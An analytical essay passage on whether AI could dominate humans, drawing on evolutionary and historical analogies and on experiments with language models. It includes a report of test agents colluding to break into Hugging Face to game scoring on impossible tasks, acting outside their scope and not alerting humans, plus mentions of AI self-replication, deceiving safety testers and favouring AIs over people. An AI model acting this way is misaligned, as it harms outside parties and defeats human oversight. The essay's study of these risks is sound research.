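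But ambition explains less of the gorillas' situation than Pinker's account suggests. Loggers, miners and farmers clear the forests where gorillas live because they want timber, metals and land, and poachers hunt gorillas for meat. Few of them want to dominate gorillas. An AI could harm people in the same way if it had a use for what they own, and many goals might give it such a use. Russell's example, quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to keep running because "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

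This reply depends on whether AI systems pursue goals in a way that makes resources and survival useful to them, and no longer on evidence from the human example. People can study that question without counting dominant species.

### Natural selection or breeding

Another reply to Pinker is that natural selection may shape AI. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and they pass those differences on. AI systems seem to meet all three. Companies build different systems, customers adopt some more than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones.

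Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, and can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught. Hendrycks expects the second agent to bring in more profit, so other companies will imitate it. He also expects companies to drop human checks after a few months without mistakes, because checking costs money. Selfish AIs could therefore spread even if nobody wants them. He adds that millions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, although a new generation of leading models currently takes months of work and a great deal of computing power.

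"Selfish" here describes an effect more than a feeling. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, uses the word for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI manager that laid off thousands of workers might be selfish in this sense even if it saw nothing wrong with doing so.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, just as wolves do. Dogs vary, they inherit their temperament, and some have more puppies than others. But breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so most breeds became meek. AI could therefore meet the conditions without becoming selfish. The outcome also depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which models to train, release and retire.

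They also point out that AI development differs from natural selection in how changes arise and spread. Natural selection mostly works through small variations that parents pass to their offspring. AI companies borrow ideas from unrelated systems and sometimes redesign their own from scratch, with some understanding of what the changes will do.

Boudry and Friederich don't claim that breeding makes AI safe. An army could breed AI for killing, just as some people breed dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral" by copying themselves without supervision.

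His example of the law-breaking agent is harder for them to answer. They compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, which are also risky. Flying has become much safer over decades of fierce competition between airlines, because everyone hears about a crash, and passengers and regulators respond. But an AI that raised profits by deceiving people without getting caught would provoke no such response. Competition among breeders favours the traits they can see and want, along with any hidden traits that help produce those traits.

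In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published another objection to the comparison with dogs. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that breeders selected animals and plants for traits that did not affect how easily people could control them. Cows bred to give more milk, for example, are no better at escaping. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could also help it deceive people and escape.

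Müller and his coauthors add that imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If a safeguard stopped 99.9 per cent of a million attempts by AIs to copy themselves, a thousand would still succeed, and the copies would probably inherit whatever helped them get through. They also note that rabies manipulates mammals without any intelligence. This counts against inferring from human dominance that only a more intelligent party can threaten people.

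Boudry replied that AI is still fully domesticated and that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is to uncontrolled evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution didn't cause this behaviour but think the behaviour could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

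In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders judged dogs by their outward behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genes. He also denies that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings gains from fooling birds because this helps its genes spread, but he argues that a released model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anybody.

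That seems too strong. If one version of a model passes a safety test by misleading the testers and another answers honestly and fails, the company may release the first and build its successors from it. Boudry and Friederich accept that selfish AIs could hide their motives this way, but object that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to have caused the selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing. They concede that a catastrophe could still happen in other ways.

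The AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to all biological metaphors for engineered systems. She argues that people have a different kind of responsibility for what they engineer than for what evolves. Her objection applies to comparing AI to a dog as much as to a wolf, because either comparison can make AI's character seem like something that happens to its makers.

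### How one species treats many others

Even if AI had human motives, the way humans treat less intelligent animals would not show how AI would treat people. Humans are far more intelligent than gorillas, rats, cattle, dogs and ants, but treat each of them very differently. They have destroyed much of the gorillas' habitat. They poison rats but can't get rid of them. They breed cattle for slaughter, keep dogs as pets, and mostly ignore ants.

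The size of the gap in intelligence doesn't explain these differences. Gorillas are probably the most intelligent of the five and are by far the scarcest. Pigs and dogs seem to be about equally intelligent, yet people kill more than a billion pigs a year for meat and spend large sums on vets for their dogs. Different people treat rats as vermin, laboratory animals or pets.

How humans treat another species can also change while the gap in intelligence stays the same. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to about 600 by 2016, as guards protected them, vets treated them, and tourists paid to see them.

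A defender of the gorilla problem can accept all this. In Russell's version, the more intelligent species makes the decisions, but other things determine what it decides. Rats show that the power to decide has limits. They breed quickly and can live almost anywhere on what people throw away, so centuries of traps and poison have not eliminated them. Gorillas reproduce slowly and need forests. People also reproduce slowly, but like rats they can live in many places.

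### Neanderthals

Other cases might be more informative than that of gorillas, particularly if the weaker party was also highly intelligent. Neanderthals made tools, controlled fire and had brains about as large as those of modern humans. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe and Asia.

In a 2015 talk quoted by AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom asked why Neanderthals and chimpanzees had not flicked humanity's "off switch", although they had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent AI would be much better at this.

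This may be true of humans and chimpanzees, but nobody knows whether modern humans outwitted the Neanderthals. Archaeologists disagree about whether there was any important difference in intelligence. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups and suffered from inbreeding, and a changing climate or new diseases may also have harmed them.

The biologists Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed in 2017 that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without any advantage in ability. In their model, groups of both kinds die out at random and neighbouring groups take their places. Modern humans also keep arriving from a larger population in Africa. Neanderthal groups have no such source of replacements, so they eventually disappear. Superior intelligence may still have contributed to the actual outcome.

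The Neanderthals did not vanish completely, because they had children with modern humans. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa inherited about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2017 that merging with machines was probably the best outcome for people, since two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. The Neanderthal case shows that a merger can leave very little of one party.

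### Encounters between unequal societies

When Pinker states the argument he rejects, he adds that technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones. European colonisation provides many examples. After British settlers arrived in Tasmania in 1803, violence and disease reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred within about thirty years.

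The colonisers belonged to the same species as the people they invaded, but they had guns, ships, states that could raise money and armies, and often diseases to which they were more resistant. These encounters show what can happen when groups of similar intelligence have unequal power. An AI system could likewise gain power over people through money, weapons or control of infrastructure without surpassing them at everything.

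The results varied widely. For centuries, European traders in West Africa mostly stayed on the coast, because malaria killed so many of them and African states were strong enough to set terms. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 and stayed independent for another 40 years. Hernán Cortés started with only a few hundred Spaniards and conquered the Aztec capital with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. People facing a powerful AI might be just as divided.

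The colonisers' aims also mattered. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that settlers who wanted land tended to remove the people living on it, while colonisers who depended on local labour kept people alive to exploit them. This fits the earlier finding that being needed can protect people's lives without protecting their welfare.

Colonial history offers more cases than the example of gorillas does, but they are not independent, because a handful of empires accounted for many of them and copied one another. Both sides were also human. They could have children together, they understood each other's suffering, and some colonists campaigned against the cruelty of others. An AI might share none of this with people, although it might also lack the colonisers' greed for land and status.

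### Clever animals that never dominated

Crows and octopuses are a different test case because they evolved intelligence separately from humans. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to pull insects out of holes, and octopuses can solve puzzles to get food, but neither dominates other species. AI Impacts makes a similar point about elephants, which are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to have dominated them in any sense.

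Dolphins may be the best example of intelligent animals that did not take control of their environment. According to the neuroscientist Lori Marino, some dolphins and their relatives had larger brains for their body size than any other animal until our own genus overtook them within the past few million years. They had held that lead for millions of years.

If crows, octopuses, elephants and dolphins count as four failures alongside one human success, the estimated chance that an intelligent species comes to dominate drops from 0.67 to 0.29 with the uniform prior. With Beta(0.1, 0.1), which gave the highest estimate after one trial, it drops from 0.92 to 0.21, below the estimate from the uniform prior.

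It isn't clear that octopuses and dolphins count as evidence against the idea that intelligence leads to dominance. Octopuses usually live alone and die within a few years, so they have little chance to teach each other anything, and dolphins have no hands and cannot light a fire underwater. Perhaps intelligence leads to dominance only above some threshold, or only when combined with language, long lives and the ability to make things. Humans are the only living species with all of these, so it is hard to say which were necessary. An AI could have language and an indefinite lifespan and still depend on people to make things.

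### What one case can establish

A single case can prove that something is possible. Humans show that a species can use thought and cooperation to gain power over the survival of physically much stronger ones, and can drive some of them to extinction without intending to. Anyone who argues that this could never happen to humans would need to explain why AI is different.

One case can also refute a universal rule. People are far more capable than cattle but don't ignore them, so a far superior party doesn't always ignore a weaker one. People also protect mountain gorillas, so a superior party doesn't always destroy whatever is in its way.

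The human case alone cannot establish how often intelligence leads to dominance, or how often dominance leads to extinction. It also cannot separate the effects of intelligence from those of ambition, culture or hands, since humans have them all. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* suggests a way to get more cases. Behaviour leaves few fossils, so researchers can learn more about how minds might have turned out differently by building artificial ones, as neural networks or evolving robots.

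People have to decide what to do before such evidence is available. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle to argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst outcome that experts consider plausible. Boudry replies that people applying this principle can overlook the harm of giving up a technology, and he blames it for opposition to nuclear power that led to many deaths from burning fossil fuels. He accepts that extreme and irreversible dangers may deserve special caution. He also supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, which would sacrifice much less than halting AI development and can be justified without knowing how likely a takeover is.

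## How present AI systems treat humans and other AIs

Researchers can study how AI systems deal with people before superintelligent AI exists, because language models already advise shoppers, hire staff and work in groups with other models. If these models treat humans and AIs differently, they might provide a second example to compare with the human one. Most experiments so far measure something narrower than whether a model cooperates with, competes with or ignores others, such as what it expects of a human opponent or whose writing it prefers.

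### A guessing game against humans and AIs

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a game in which every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, they will average about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If they have all worked that out, the average will be 33 and the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning gives 15, then 10, and eventually 0. Once everyone guesses 0, nobody can do better by changing their guess. A low guess therefore implies that a player expects the others to reason through many steps. In experiments with people, the most common guesses are around 22 and 33.

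Kim told 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that they were playing a guessing game against humans, other AI models, or AI models "like you", though there were no real opponents. The instructions were otherwise the same. Each model played each version 50 times, making 4,200 guesses in all.

Kim classed 21 of the 28 models as adjusting consistently to their opponents. These models typically guessed 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. GPT-3.5, one of the oldest models, typically guessed 50 against everyone. Two of the other seven models also guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans, but Kim left them out of the 21 because they didn't guess as low against AIs like themselves. Including these two, 23 of the 28 models distinguished humans from AIs.

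Kim concludes that the 21 models rank themselves as the most rational, then other AIs, then humans. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs is weak. Their median guesses were only about one point lower against AIs like themselves than against other AIs, although 12 models could hardly have shown a difference because their median guess against other AIs was already 0.

The gap between humans and AIs is much larger, but it doesn't show that the models underestimate people. Guessing 20 against humans is right if they average 30, which is a reasonable forecast of how people play. The models that guessed 0 against AIs overestimated them, because 0 is right only if the opponents also guess 0, and many didn't. If all 28 models had played one another, each making its average guess against AIs, the overall average would have been about 8.6 and the winning number about 5.8. Economists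 have studied the game for decades, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of it, and the models may have been recalling how people play.

Kim worries that models with a low opinion of human reasoning might discount what people tell them. The experiment didn't test this, because a model's guess in the game shows only how it expects its opponent to play, not how it would treat that opponent. The two can differ, as when a chess teacher expects a pupil to play badly but is still patient.

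Most of the models that failed to distinguish between human and AI opponents were old or small. But among the better models, the gap between guesses against humans and guesses against AIs didn't keep widening. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically guessed 17 against humans and 5 against AIs, while the later Claude Opus 4.1 guessed 19 and 8.

### Choosing between human and AI writing

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested how models choose when they aren't told who they are dealing with. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same models then acted as shopping or research assistants and chose between a human-written and an AI-written description of the same item, seeing each pair in both orders.

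Laurito and colleagues asked people to make the same kind of choice, to check whether the AI-written descriptions were simply better. The table shows how often each group chose the AI-written version.

| Item | AI writer | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
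| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The difference is large for products, but there is none for films that GPT-3.5 described. The human figures are rough because they come from only 13 research assistants, with six judging each type of item, but even a large error would not close a gap of 53 percentage points.

This preference could be a bias towards AIs as a group or a taste for a style that AIs share. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results to test whether each model favoured its own writing. The method adjusts for some writers being popular with every model and for some models liking all AI writing, then measures any extra preference a model shows for its own text. Across 21,828 valid choices, that extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would have detected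 a real preference of five points 97 per cent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this as a competing interest, but the analysis uses public data that others can check.

The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so a reanalysis can't show whether newer ones behave the same way. Żatuchin's survey of later research on models as judges reports mixed results. One 2026 study compared answers of equal quality and found that, of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Another study found that models gave answers from their own model family an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, looked for the same bias in recruitment, where an applicant and an employer may both use AI. According to Żatuchin, their results varied by model.

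Style explains at least part of the effect. Żatuchin cites a study in which models gave higher scores to text that was predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. Żatuchin also cites a study in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. A person who writes like a model might therefore benefit as much as a model would.

People could still lose out. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", where sellers and applicants would have to pay for AI writing to keep AI assistants from passing them over. If AI agents later did much of the buying and selling for themselves, they might gradually stop trading with people who wrote their own advertisements. All of this could happen without rivalry between AIs and humans or a wide gap in ability. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the five models, also chose AI-written product descriptions more often than people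 did.

### What models say human and AI welfare is worth

A more direct approach is to ask models to choose between outcomes for humans and outcomes for AIs. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presents models with many pairs of outcomes, uses their choices to estimate how much they value each outcome, and concludes that they have "coherent, emergent value systems". It reports that models valued themselves above humans in some cases. It also calculates exchange rates, meaning how much of one good a model would give up for another. For instance, if a model is equally likely to choose one AI's survival or ten people's, the exchange rate is ten people to one AI.

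Such an exchange rate is the closest thing available to a measurement of α, the weight that the AI in Mohseni's bargaining model gives to human welfare. But it can be misleading, because different preferences can produce the same rate. Suppose a model chooses one AI over one person two-thirds of the time, and is evenly split only when the choice is between one AI and ten people. It might value an AI ten times as much as a person. Or it might have a mild preference for the AI and be little affected by the number of people, as human donors often are when charities ask them to save 2,000 birds or 200,000.

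A model forced to choose will also give an answer when it has no settled preference. In the Laurito experiment, the models often chose by position. Żatuchin examined the 27 sets of choices for which records of the order survive, and found that the models picked the first description between 11 and 92 per cent of the time, depending on the set. In the median set, order decided 40 per cent of the items. Showing each pair in both orders stops this habit from favouring one side, but a consistent lean in the choices that order did not decide can still look like a firm view.

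An exchange rate would be more convincing if it stayed about the same when the questions were reworded and when the model could call the outcomes equally good. It should also predict what the model does when it has something to gain. Developers train models in how to talk about people and themselves, so a model's stated values may be a learned answer that has little influence on its actions. Even a reliable exchange rate would support the relative-capability claim only if it changed in the predicted way as models became more capable.

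### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR researchers, one of them Cotra, and a colleague from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

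Many of the agents had been set tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they hoped to pass anyway by learning from Hugging Face's systems how the test was scored. METR used an AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Sixty-six were interested in credentials or shared computing resources more broadly, which fits the idea that many different goals lead to the same instrumental goals. METR did not list hostility to Hugging Face among the motives.

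The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" and decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. But another agent refused to join, and one avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Another wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to some data, but dropped the idea when a different agent objected that this would be manipulative. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that tried. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

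The agents took much more account of one another than of humans. They shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. This help wasn't always voluntary, since agents that organised the work sometimes pressured others to sacrifice their chances of success. One agent decided that giving up its chances was rational because they were already close to zero.

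The agents may have sided with each other for reasons other than loyalty to AIs. The other agents had the same problem and could offer useful information, while Hugging Face's staff had no part in the conversation. People taking an impossible exam together might also share answers and forget about the person the answers belonged to. An OpenAI researcher also said that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in some situations. Testing whether the agents were loyal to AIs or to colleagues would require putting humans on the same team.

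The findings also call for caution because about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a single research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so the 700 participants' decisions can't be counted as independent. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts because they were so long, and that model had also powered some of the attackers. METR found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied.

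Even so, the case counts against the first part of the relative-capability claim, that AI systems cooperate with humans because they need humans. These agents ran on computers that people had built and could switch off, but that dependence gave them no reason to respect a company whose consent they didn't need. They also had little future to protect, because their runs would end within days.

The agents' behaviour towards Hugging Face was closest to harmful indifference. A defender of the claim might argue that they were better at hacking than most people and so belong in one of its other categories. But they didn't leave Hugging Face alone, as the claim predicts far superior machines would, and they weren't competing with it for anything scarce.

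### Whether language models are a second example

Language models are very different from humans in some ways, since they didn't evolve and have no bodies or families, but they learned from human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained as assistants, produced favorable sentences about their own group and unfavorable ones about others, much as people do, and so did some of the trained assistants.

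This makes favouritism towards AIs hard to interpret. A model that called other AIs "we" and put them first might be doing what intelligent beings generally do. It might equally be applying a human habit to a new group, in which case its behaviour would derive from the human example and not be a separate one. Good treatment of people is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect what developers rewarded when training the model as an assistant more than how intelligent systems behave.

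The models are not independent of one another either, since companies train them on overlapping text and in similar ways. Statisticians can express the effect of this as an effective sample size. If every pair among *n* models has a correlation of ρ, their average carries as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With Kim's 28 models and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 1.9. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 2. The true correlation is unknown, but the similar tastes of the models in Laurito's experiment suggest that it isn't small.

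However, models' judgements can differ from those of the people whose writing they learned from. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions more than twice as often as people did. They are therefore best seen as an example that is partly independent of humans. That is enough for the attack on Hugging Face to show that AI systems can harm people while depending on them, wherever that behaviour came from.

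It is much harder to infer how a far more capable AI would behave. GPT-3.5 never carried out the attack, but it lacked the ability, so this is no evidence of whether it would have done so if it could. Similarly, current models may behave well because of their training, because they lack the opportunity to do otherwise, or because people can replace them. Good behaviour that came from training might last as AI became more capable, but the other two reasons would weaken.

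### How to test the claim

A better test would take the same measurement across models of increasing capability. It would need at least three levels, because comparing only weak and strong models could miss the rivalry that the claim predicts at intermediate levels. Ideally, the models would differ in size but have the same training. Developers usually change both from one generation to the next, so it is hard to tell which change altered a model's behaviour.

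The experiment should also vary whether the opponent is human or AI separately from how skilled it is. Kim's game could include human game theorists and a small, error-prone AI among the opponents. If models guessed low against the game theorists and high against the weak AI, they would be responding to skill rather than to whether the opponent was human.

The most informative change would be to vary capability and need separately. Suppose an AI system and a person share a fixed amount of computing time, and the system can take some of the person's. In one version the system needs an answer that only the person has, and in the other it can finish the job alone. If the relative-capability claim is right, a more capable system should treat the person differently even when it needs the answer just as much. In Mohseni's model, capability alone does not affect whether sharing benefits both sides,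 so the system's behaviour should depend mainly on whether it needs the answer.

In areas where machines are far ahead of people, researchers could already test whether an AI would take resources from a human partner it doesn't need. In chess, for example, a human partner no longer adds anything, but a language model with a chess program could still gain by taking the partner's share of the computing time.
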